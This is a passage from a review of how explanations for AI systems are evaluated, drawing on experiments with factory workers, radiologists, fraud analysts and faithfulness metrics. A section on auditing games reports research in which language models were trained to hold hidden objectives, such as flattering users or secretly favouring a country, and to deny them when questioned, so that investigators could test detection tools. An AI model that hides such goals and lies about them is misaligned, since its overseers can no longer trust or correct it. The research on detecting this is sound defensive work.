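*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that meet most of these requirements. One took place at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, where workers check circuit boards for missing, wrong or faulty components. The workers had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 boards, 28 of them defective, from photographs. Next to each photograph they saw a faultless board for reference and an AI system's quality score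 from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. Randomly chosen workers also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the system had found something unusual.

In the other experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked at 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one lung lesion. They also saw an AI score, with or without a heatmap. The factory workers made 9,600 assessments and the radiologists 5,650.

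The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of defective boards that a worker rejected and the share of good boards that the worker approved. A worker who approved every board would have an ordinary accuracy of 86 percent but a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent.

| Result | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
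| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Typical time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | 10.71 s | 10.29 s |

The differences in balanced accuracy are statistically significant, but the differences in time are not. In the factory, the heatmaps improved every measure of accuracy, and the median worker's error rate was a fifth of the rate without them. The radiologists found no more lesions with heatmaps than without, so their whole gain in balanced accuracy came from healthy patients. The published averages imply that they correctly cleared about 77 percent of the healthy X-rays with heatmaps and 68 percent without.

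Neither experiment had a group working without AI, so we cannot tell whether the score alone helped. It may not have, because the AI system alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 percent in the factory, and workers who saw only its score did considerably worse, often by rejecting correct advice. Workers who also saw heatmaps did slightly better than the system, and 73 percent of them beat it individually.

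Defects and lesions were also more common than in everyday work. Senoner and colleagues think this made little difference because participants in both arms saw the same images, but the size of the gain could still change if defects and lesions appeared at their usual rate. The final factory sample had only 48 workers, after Senoner and colleagues excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved everything. Leaving out slow workers could make an explanation that slows people down look better than it is, but the results held when they put the excluded participants back in.

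### Following good advice and catching bad advice

Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help people follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Both happened in the factory, but the radiologists accepted more of the wrong outputs as well as more of the correct ones.

The evidence on wrong outputs is thinner than the number of assessments suggests. The AI system found 26 of the 28 defective boards, and its balanced accuracy implies that it passed 169 of the 172 good ones, so it was wrong about only five boards. It seems from the percentages that 26 workers had heatmaps and 22 did not. Those with heatmaps accepted a wrong output 4 times in 130, and those without did so 15 times in 110. The same calculation gives five wrong outputs for the X-rays: two missed lesions and three false alarms. All the radiologists saw the same five, and a different five might have produced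 a different result. The article gives no significance test for the radiologists' drop from 57.7 to 50.8 percent.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), however, found a similar pattern. Explanations in words raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The share of wrong advice they overruled fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Explanations that only made the AI more persuasive could have produced these figures.

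The factory workers may have done better because they could check the heatmap immediately. If it marked an empty socket, they could look at the reference board to see whether a component belonged there. The radiologists had no picture of the same patient's chest without a lesion. Senoner and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two tasks also differed in difficulty and in how reliable the AI was.

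The radiology result shows why a single accuracy figure is not an adequate metric. Heatmaps added about 10 correct decisions for every 100 correct AI outputs and lost about 7 for every 100 wrong ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, heatmaps are worth having unless the AI is wrong more than 58 percent of the time. But if accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, heatmaps do more harm than good once the AI is wrong more than about 12 percent of the time. The AI in the experiment was wrong 10 percent of the time, just below that threshold.

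The choice of metric can change whether people seem to add anything to the AI. On all 50 X-rays, radiologists with heatmaps were right about 79 percent of the time, while the AI alone was right 90 percent of the time. But the radiologists had higher balanced accuracy, at 83.8 percent against the AI's 82.2 percent, because the AI missed two of the seven lesions and balanced accuracy gives those seven images as much weight as the 43 healthy ones. A hospital that employs radiologists to catch lesions the AI misses would need to measure how often they do so. The share of the AI's wrong outputs that radiologists overrule is too coarse for this, since it combines missed lesions with false alarms.

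The plant faces the same choice. If operators are there to catch the bearing model's mistakes, a test should include enough mistakes to measure how often operators catch them. Past warnings in their natural proportions may contain only a handful of mistakes.

### The same three analysts, twice

The two fraud experiments had all three arms, and their results show how much depends on the rest of the design. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional analysts who review purchases from an online retailer. A model gives each purchase a risk score. The retailer's system accepts or declines the clear cases automatically, and the analysts decide the uncertain ones.

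The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed the six most important features in the same layout, so the analysts could not prefer one method because of its appearance.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and different purchases. They made the fraud rate, costs and choice of actions more realistic, and added two placebo arms. The explanations listed randomly picked features in one arm and irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an internet address, in the other. If a placebo works as well as SHAP, the benefit can't come from what SHAP reveals about the model.

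| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
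| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 experiment, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy, with SHAP adding almost 9 points compared with the score alone. Jesus and colleagues report that none of these gains was statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described them as significant. The analysts were most accurate with no AI at all, so without that arm, the experiment would have made SHAP look like a clear improvement.

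The last column comes from the 2022 experiment's main measure, *percent dollar regret*. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated its weights from the retailer's data and from conversations with the analysts. Approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, because the shop loses the goods, pays fees and attracts more fraud. Blocking an honest purchase costs 0.8 times its value, since half of these customers will probably pay another way and few will leave for good. Approving an honest purchase brings in four times its value, counting the customer's later orders. The measure is therefore

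revenue lost = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of honest purchases blocked) / (4 × value of all honest purchases)

By this measure, none of the explanations differed significantly from the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The placebos gave much the same results as the real explanations, so the experiment provides no evidence that the content of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions.

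Accuracy would have been a poor way to compare the explanations. Analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue, because they approved more purchases, including more fraudulent ones. Since 15 percent of purchases were fraudulent, approving every purchase would have given an accuracy of 85 percent, higher than any arm achieved.

The time figures also depend on an assumption by Amarasinghe and colleagues, who added ten minutes for each purchase that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. The score reduced these referrals from 5.9 to 2.2 percent of purchases, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved. A retailer whose senior staff need only two minutes per referral would save much less time.

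The benefit of explanations also disappeared when performance was measured by ordinary accuracy, so realistic costs alone do not explain its loss. The fraud rate, the available actions and the number of cases had also changed, and it is unclear which change mattered most. The 2021 gains were not significant, so some of them may have been chance. Another weakness of both experiments is that explanations always came last. In 2022, SHAP also came before the other methods and the placebos. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore explanations, which would make SHAP look slow compared with the methods tested later.

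The results also do not prove that the explanations were harmless. Analysts caught 49.3 percent of frauds with the score alone and 38.4 percent with SHAP, but each arm had only about 75 frauds among its 500 purchases, too few to tell a drop of this size from chance. A realistic fraud rate makes the experiment more relevant but leaves less evidence about the most expensive errors. The plant would have the same problem with its nine recorded failures. It could show operators extra failure cases and weight the results to match the true rate, though operators who see many failures may become more suspicious than usual.

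The analysts felt that the explanations helped. They were sure of their decisions 24 percent of the time with the score alone and 27 to 36 percent of the time with a real explanation. They rated the placebo explanations much lower, so they could recognise a bad explanation, but their decisions were no better with the real explanations.

Interviews showed differences in how analysts used the explanations that were not visible in the averages. One analyst ignored explanations that made no sense and worked faster that way. Another checked each explanation against the purchase details and expected to speed up as trust grew. They wanted explanations they could easily verify, and information about how accurate an explanation had been on earlier purchases. Neither experiment gave them the feedback on their decisions that they receive at work, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation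 deserved attention.

### What many experiments find together

The Siemens workers gained a great deal from explanations, while the fraud analysts apparently gained nothing. To see which result is more typical, Haag (2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles in the paper *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. All the experiments had people choose between fixed options, such as whether a review was genuine, and compared separate groups. The requirement for separate groups excludes designs like that of the fraud experiments, in which the same people worked in every arm.

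To compare experiments with different tasks, Haag divided the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread between individuals' scores. If that spread is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

| Comparison | Effect | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
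| The same, experiments at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, experiments at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

The first two rows show how misleading an experiment can be without a group that gets AI but no explanations. With a spread of 10 points, people with AI and explanations do about 5 points better than people with no help, but only about 1 point better than people with just the AI.

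Even that point is uncertain, because the effect was larger in experiments with a higher risk of bias. Haag rated this risk for each experiment, based on problems such as unclear randomisation or excluding participants after the fact. Without the high-risk experiments, the average effect falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these figures are too close together to support a ranking.

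On the same scale, the Siemens effect is about 1.0 and the radiology effect about 0.5, both far above the average. Both could still be right, because an average near zero can include tasks where explanations help a lot and others where they do harm. Haag found moderate variation between experiments, much of it due to a few unusual results. Haag's analysis also covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether explanations save or waste time.

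*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 experiments and other user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. Forty-seven of them compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these, 26 reported a benefit, 14 reported harm and 33 reported no effect on at least one measure. The counts total more than 47 because a study could report a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They ignore the size of each result, so they cannot be used to calculate an average effect.

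Müller found that the task mattered more than the method used to make the map. People who had to judge the image, for example by naming a bird or diagnosing a disease, seldom benefited from the map, and when they did, the AI was usually right. People who had to judge the AI benefited more often, mainly when it was wrong. For example, a highlighted watermark does little to help someone identify an animal, but it is very informative to someone checking whether the model has learned the wrong thing.

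Only six of the studies used experts in the subject of the images, and saliency maps did not usually help them. In one, doctors with maps diagnosed more accurately when the disease was present, but also wrongly diagnosed healthy patients more often. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, raised fewer false alarms. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data in which expert dermatologists did no better with AI advice and an explanation than with the advice alone. Combining independent judgements from the dermatologists and the AI raised accuracy by 3 percentage points.

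Müller's account of when maps help may explain why the Siemens result was so good. A map shows where something is, so it should be most useful when people know what a fault looks like but may not spot it. This fits a missing component on a crowded circuit board and the simplified inspection task with chocolate bars. The review could not test the idea on real models, because the available experiments on finding targets did not test the AI alone. An attribution for the pump is less like a map of the fault. It identifies an unusual reading, which the operator can probably already see on the screen, but does not show what caused it.

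### When the users are AI engineers

Saliency maps helped most consistently when people were looking for faults in a model, which is part of an AI engineer's job. Professional developers told researchers they used the maps to check whether a model relied on the wrong features. Some stopped looking once they had found one apparent problem in a few examples.

A researcher testing tools for this job needs a model with a known fault. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic organised an exercise in which teams with different tools searched a language model for a hidden objective planted during its training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues call this kind of test an *auditing game* in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). As in the factory experiment, participants do a realistic job, the organisers know the right answer, and those without a tool serve as the control for those who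 have it.

If teams with a tool find the flaw more often or sooner than teams without it, the tool has done more than produce a plausible picture of the model's internals. But if only a few teams take part, a skilled team may succeed despite a poor tool. Testing one planted flaw also gives little evidence about other flaws, just as testing five wrong AI outputs gives little evidence about the rest.

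Later researchers ran more investigations by using AI agents as the investigators. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. With the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0 percent.

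Tools that examine a model's internal activity did less well. Sparse autoencoders, which split the activity into labelled features, gave little benefit on any type of model. Some tools produced good clues but still did not help the agent, because it used the tools too little, could not separate the clues from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. A formal score for the quality of the clues would not have shown this. However, the agent is still a proxy for human engineers.

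The scoring was also generous. The agent could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, and every model had something to find. A tool that led to nine wrong guesses for each correct one would not have been penalized, whereas an engineer would have to investigate all ten.

Karvonen and colleagues asked whether success with planted flaws carries over to faults that arise naturally. They collected odd behaviours from ordinary use and changed the user's request to find the cause. For example, one model misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they replaced the parameter names "max" and "min" with neutral letters. An AI agent then had to predict which changes would alter the behaviour. Three tools that had worked in earlier auditing games, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions.

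They think planted flaws are easier to find because the training leaves an unusual concept in the model's activity that is unrelated to the conversation. An investigator can find it by looking for whatever seems out of place. In the random-number example, the cause was an ordinary part of the request. The tools often picked up both the parameter names and the mistake, but rarely that one caused the other. The two kinds of test also set different tasks, finding an unknown flaw and predicting the effect of a given change, so the planting may not explain the whole contrast.

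The plant's developers could run their own small auditing game. They could train one copy of the bearing model to treat cold weather as a sign of failure and leave another unchanged. Engineers would then try, with and without SHAP, to identify which copy had a fault and what it was. Including the unchanged copy would let the developers measure how often the explanations lead engineers to report faults that do not exist.

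## Whether cheap scores predict what matters

In an auditing game, organisers test a tool by hiding a fault they know about. Researchers can test an automated score similarly by building a model that relies on a known cause and checking whether explanations that name this cause score better. They can also compare the score with how well people do when they use the explanations. The first check is about faithfulness and the second is about usefulness, so a score may pass one and fail the other.

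### Planting the answer

For an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance which explanation is correct, so nobody can tell whether the best-scoring explanation is the right one. Asking people to mark the relevant part of the input doesn't solve this because, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a network may rely on features that people don't use.

Suppose the plant's developers build two simple models. Model A computes the risk as 0.10 + 0.80v, where v is vibration, and model B computes it as 0.10 + 0.80t, where t is temperature. When all readings are 1, both give a risk of 0.90. An explanation that ranks vibration first is faithful to A but not to B. For model A, the deletion area is 0.23 if vibration comes first and 0.50 if temperature does. Lower is better, so the deletion score passes this test. Entropy fails it because it is the same whichever sensor gets the credit.

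Over many such pairs, the developers can calculate what researchers call *diagnosticity*:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

Most models learn from data, so developers can encourage a model to use a planted cause but can't be sure that it does. Baer and colleagues note that high accuracy on specially built data does not guarantee that a model relies on the intended features. If every recorded failure happened in winter, the bearing model might learn to rely on the outdoor temperature, or on the higher current the motor draws when its grease is stiff. If it relied on the current, a faithful explanation would identify the current and fail a test whose expected answer was the weather. Before using the model to judge scores, the developers should change only the outdoor temperature and check whether the model's output changes.

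A *model-randomisation check*, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, needs no planted cause. The researcher replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and explains the same input again. If the explanation barely changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. The check was meant for explanation methods, but researchers can also use it to test scores. They score both explanations against the trained model, and a good score should usually rank the trained model's explanation higher. This is a minimal test, because a score that passes may still fail to separate two plausible explanations.

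### Seven scores for written explanations

Random text is not believable as an explanation, so it can't stand in for a bad one the way random numbers can stand in for a bad attribution. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead created pairs of plausible explanations by changing facts in language models. For example, they could edit one copy of a model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another so that it treats London as the capital. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. The explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

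They tested seven scores on two language models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. One was simulatability. Another, Counterfactual Edits, inserts a random word into the question and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word. Four others alter the reasoning a model writes before its answer, by cutting it short, adding mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with dots. Rewording should leave the answer unchanged, while the other three alterations should affect it if the model uses the reasoning. The seventh, CC-SHAP, compares the words in the question that contribute to the answer with those that contribute to the explanation.

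The four tasks were checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects in a category and answering multi-step questions. The table shows diagnosticity for three of them, with Qwen's result before Gemma's. The CC-SHAP row is for reasoning written before the answer.

| Score | Facts | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Edits | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01, 0.08 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02 |
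| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Rewording | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |

Zaman and Srivastava compare these figures with a random baseline of 0.50. Rewording was the most reliable score. It beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in five of eight measurements, but still picked the wrong explanation about four times in ten. No score significantly beat the baseline on the multi-step questions.

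The near-zero results are less bad than they look, because the first two scores have only a few possible values and often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. Even a score that gave each explanation 0 or 1 by a separate coin toss would reach only 0.25. Counterfactual Edits usually gives both explanations the same verdict, because neither is likely to mention a randomly inserted adjective. A score that ties is of little use for choosing between explanations, but it doesn't systematically rate the wrong one higher.

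The best result also varied with the model and the way the facts were changed. Replacing the reasoning with dots reached 0.82 on facts for Qwen but only 0.28 for Gemma, where it ranked the wrong explanation higher most of the time. Both results came from placing the changed facts in the model's prompt. When Zaman and Srivastava changed Qwen's internal weights instead, the 0.82 fell to 0.46. A developer who validated this score on one model with one kind of edit could easily have chosen one that fails on the next model.

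The test also depends on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring which explanation in each pair the edited model assigned a higher probability. It was the supposedly faithful one in nearly all the pairs about facts but in fewer than half of those about analogies, perhaps because the analogy edits contradicted very well-known facts. The analogy results, which are not in the table, may therefore reflect failed edits more than the quality of the scores.

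Two scores can agree because they share the same error, so comparing them with each other can't replace checking them against a known answer. Sun built a framework, FaithMATE, to test whether a model trained to do better on one faithfulness score also improves on others. Sun describes it as a way to diagnose how the scores are related, and does not treat any of them as the true measure.

### Automated scores and human performance

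Two studies of image classifiers from 2021 compared automated scores with how well people performed. The first, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), asked 320 lay participants to decide whether a classifier had labelled a picture correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label.

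On pictures of everyday objects and animals, participants were right 72.4 percent of the time with the classifier's confidence alone and 72.6 percent with heatmaps from GradCAM, a popular method that had passed the randomisation check. They were right 72.1 percent of the time with heatmaps from a program that finds the most noticeable object and ignores the classifier. The similar pictures raised accuracy to 76.1 percent. On dog breeds, neither GradCAM nor the similar pictures helped.

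Nguyen and colleagues then compared human accuracy with three common scores that measure how well a heatmap matches a box people drew around the object. Across 150 correctly classified pictures in each set, the highest correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. For GradCAM on dogs, and for a second heatmap method on both sets, correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

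These scores measure agreement with human expectations, so their failure is not evidence against deletion or infidelity. The correlations probably also understate any real relationship, because some pictures had only two participants for each kind of explanation. Two answers give a very uncertain estimate of human accuracy on a picture, and this random error weakens the correlations.

The other study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), did test deletion. It recruited 1,150 people and used forward simulation. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new pictures. Some also saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them while predicting, so the heatmaps couldn't give away the answers.

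Colin and colleagues used three scenarios. In the first, a planted shortcut led a classifier to distinguish huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of by the animal. In the second, people had to learn how a classifier separated two families of leaves that look much alike to non-experts. In the third, a classifier often confused two kinds of fox. Colin and colleagues divided participants' accuracy with heatmaps by their accuracy without them, summarised this ratio over the three rounds, and called it *utility*. A value above 1 means that the heatmaps helped.

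GradCAM did best on the huskies and wolves. By the third round, people who had studied its heatmaps predicted 84 percent of the classifier's outputs, compared with 63 percent for those who had seen no heatmaps. Some methods also helped with the leaves, but none helped with the foxes.

Deletion scores did not predict these results. In the two scenarios where heatmaps could help, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Colin and colleagues suggest that focusing too much on faithfulness may make explanations less useful. But each scenario had only six methods, and with six points a correlation has to exceed 0.81 in size to be statistically significant, so the negative relationship may be due to chance. The evidence that deletion scores are a poor guide to choosing a method is stronger than the evidence that a focus on faithfulness makes explanations less useful.

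The similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes was a better predictor. Heatmaps tended to fail when those regions looked alike. This makes sense because a heatmap that highlights a fox's ears shows where to look but not which feature of the ears matters. The plant's attribution has the same limitation. It can correctly give most of the credit to vibration without showing an engineer whether the cause was its strength, its frequency or a sudden rise.

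### Newer tests

Comparing existing methods makes it hard to isolate the effect of faithfulness, because their heatmaps also differ in appearance and complexity. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem in 2026 by constructing their own explanations. They simulated a classifier of signals over time, so they knew exactly which part of each signal determined the output. They then highlighted a region that overlapped with that part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent.

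Researchers randomly divided the 200 participants among the four levels. Participants first predicted the classifier's output for 20 signals, learning the right answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without feedback. People who saw explanations with 70 or 55 percent overlap did worse than those who saw fully correct ones. Performance did not fall further between 70 and 55 percent, and the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive.

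Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted much better than chance. Some predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. Participants' ratings matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, which makes it hard to use ratings to find bad explanations.

Baer and colleagues also review three earlier experiments in which plainly wrong explanations reduced people's performance. Together, these results suggest that correctness may work better as a minimum requirement than as a way to rank explanation methods. A plant should reject a method that often names the wrong sensor, but it has little reason to expect operators to notice a small improvement in an already good score. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive, so it is still unclear how high the minimum should be.

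*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven scores for counterfactual explanations with ratings from 167 people. Participants rated 85 explanations about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Across all the explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. It measures how much closer the changed case is to real cases in its new class than to those in any other class.

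The relationships also depended on the topic. The diversity score, which is higher when the changed features are more independent of one another, correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms and positively with those for obesity. No score was reliably related to the ratings for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues then used all 127 possible combinations of the seven scores to predict the ratings. On average, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the mean rating every time. Adding more scores did not reliably help, so a report that lists seven weak scores is not necessarily better than one that lists three.

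With only 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It also measured people's opinions, which can differ from how well they decide, as in the loan experiment by Chae and colleagues. A score that fails to predict ratings might still predict better decisions, but Liedeker and colleagues did not test this.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested standard scores for explanations based on Shapley values with professional analysts. After controlling for case difficulty, model error and the analysts' experience, it found no positive association between the scores and how clear the analysts found an explanation or how confident they felt. Analysts tended to be less confident when explanations were shorter. This contradicts the usual assumption that people prefer shorter explanations, although lower confidence could be good if the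 model is wrong.

### When the simplified task gives the wrong answer

Forward simulation is a stand-in for real decisions, so it needs validation too. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two directly in an earlier pair of experiments. Participants saw pictures of 24 meals, and a simulated AI system judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given percentage. The system was right 75 percent of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the system had supposedly recognised.

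In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the system's judgement. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 18 had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation and both kinds of explanation.

| Result | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
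| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

People preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar meals when they had to predict the AI's decision, but favored explanations that listed ingredients when they had to decide for themselves. A developer who followed the preferences of people doing the real task would therefore have chosen the explanation that helped them catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

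Neither the simplified task nor the decision task showed a difference in overall accuracy between the explanations. But the simplified task missed the difference in cases where the AI was wrong, which would matter most at a plant if its operators are there to catch false alarms.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people must study an AI's explanation to predict its output, but can ignore it when making a decision. In a further study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as in the prediction task. Talking probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. The plant should therefore be careful about asking operators to comment on each explanation during a test, because they won't do this on shift.

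Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. In the "actual" task, explanations raised participants' accuracy from 68 percent with the recommendation alone to 74 percent. However, the participants were online volunteers judging photographs of food, so we can't infer how professionals would do when mistakes have serious consequences.

### A table of tasks and methods

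One comparison can't show which proxy suits which job. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table, with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, to find patterns across many comparisons.

A technique called *matrix factorisation* could then look for a few hidden factors behind the results. It represents each cell as

performance of method j on task i ≈ Σₖ aᵢₖ × bⱼₖ

Here bⱼₖ is how much method j provides of factor k, and aᵢₖ is how much task i benefits from it. Websites use similar calculations to recommend films, even though each viewer has rated only a few. In the same way, researchers could use the table to predict how well a method would work on a task where nobody has tried it.

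The algorithm would not name the factors, so researchers would have to guess what they meant and test the guesses. Suppose one factor reflected how quickly people can read an explanation, and mattered most for tasks like stopping the pump. If the number of inputs an explanation mentions closely tracked that factor, it would be a reasonable proxy for the operator's task. It might be useless for locating a fault, which could depend on another factor. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest testing such ideas in cheaper experiments with simplified tasks.

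No full version of the table seems to exist. In 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues still listed designing standard datasets and benchmarks for explanations as an open problem. The utility results from Colin and colleagues are a small version of it, but their participants were lay people predicting a classifier's output.

| Scenario | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | GradCAM | Occlusion | Gradient × Input |
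|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| Leaves | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Foxes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

GradCAM improved accuracy by 34 percent on huskies and wolves and 10 percent on leaves, while Saliency improved it by 6 and 13 percent. If a single factor explained the gains, the same methods would help most in every row, so there may be at least two factors, though the differences in the leaves row are small enough to be chance. The table is too small to tell, because a calculation with two factors would have nearly as many adjustable numbers as there are cells and could fit almost any results.

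A table of 20 tasks and 20 methods would be large enough to be informative, but it would have 400 cells to fill. Colin and colleagues paid about 50 dollars to test one method in one scenario, because participants needed only five to eight minutes and no expertise. In the fraud experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, professional analysts had to review 500 purchases for each kind of explanation. Factorisation still works when some cells are empty, but every new explanation method adds another column, and the older columns become less useful as people stop using those methods.

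### Treating each property as a hypothesis

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a more modest approach than the full table, which they call *task-grounded objective evaluation*. They treat a property such as stability as a hypothesis until a score for it has predicted how well particular people do a particular task. They expect that developers can then use the score in place of some later human tests, but not all.

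For example, people at the plant might predict that engineers will find faults sooner when an explanation has a lower max-sensitivity. To test this, the developers could make several versions of the explanation that differ mainly in stability, randomly assign engineers to each, and time them. If the more stable versions don't save time, stability may still matter for another reason, but the developers can't claim that it helps engineers find faults sooner.

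The proposal responds to an imbalance that Moshkovitz and colleagues found in their survey of 617 papers, far more of which claimed to test faithfulness than included a user study. In 77 percent of the papers, the main contribution was a new explanation method. Seventeen percent proposed a new metric, and 11 percent tried explanations on people. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they also questioned, only 12 percent had run a user study, and 24 percent had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Although 44 percent did not know how to check the quality of explanations, 76 percent said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. About 71 percent of the respondents worked in universities, so their answers may not represent industrial engineers well.

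Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections to putting such foundations before new methods. One objection is that many existing methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them and try new ones first. They reply that clear goals and tests would also apply to future methods and need not depend on refining the current ones.

A second objection is that quick, informal work can help people now, while foundations may take years. They accept that such work can be useful, but expect better foundations to prevent wasted effort later. They offer little evidence for this prediction. A plant that needs to choose an explanation method this month might reasonably pick SHAP and see how engineers use it.

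The third objection is that theory often follows practice, as it did in deep learning, where researchers found methods that worked before they understood why. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, since predictions became more accurate on shared tests, and that explanation research has no comparable sign. This is their most convincing reply, because experiments with people give little reason to think that a better deletion score shows progress.

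They provide less evidence about whether validated scores would save money. If a plant has to test ten versions of an explanation on engineers to validate a score, it saves nothing until the score has replaced at least ten later tests. The validation may also not transfer to another plant, or even to another program that is supposed to compute the same score. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) reports that researchers use the same names for different calculations. The plant would need to record the exact formula, the baseline values, the task and the people involved.

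A validated score can also stop predicting whether explanations help people once developers optimise for it. If short explanations helped operators in the original experiment, a developer could keep improving the score by removing sensors from the list until the operators lacked information they needed. The plant would have to repeat the human test whenever the explanations moved far outside the range that the experiment covered.

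## Finding out what operators, engineers and managers need

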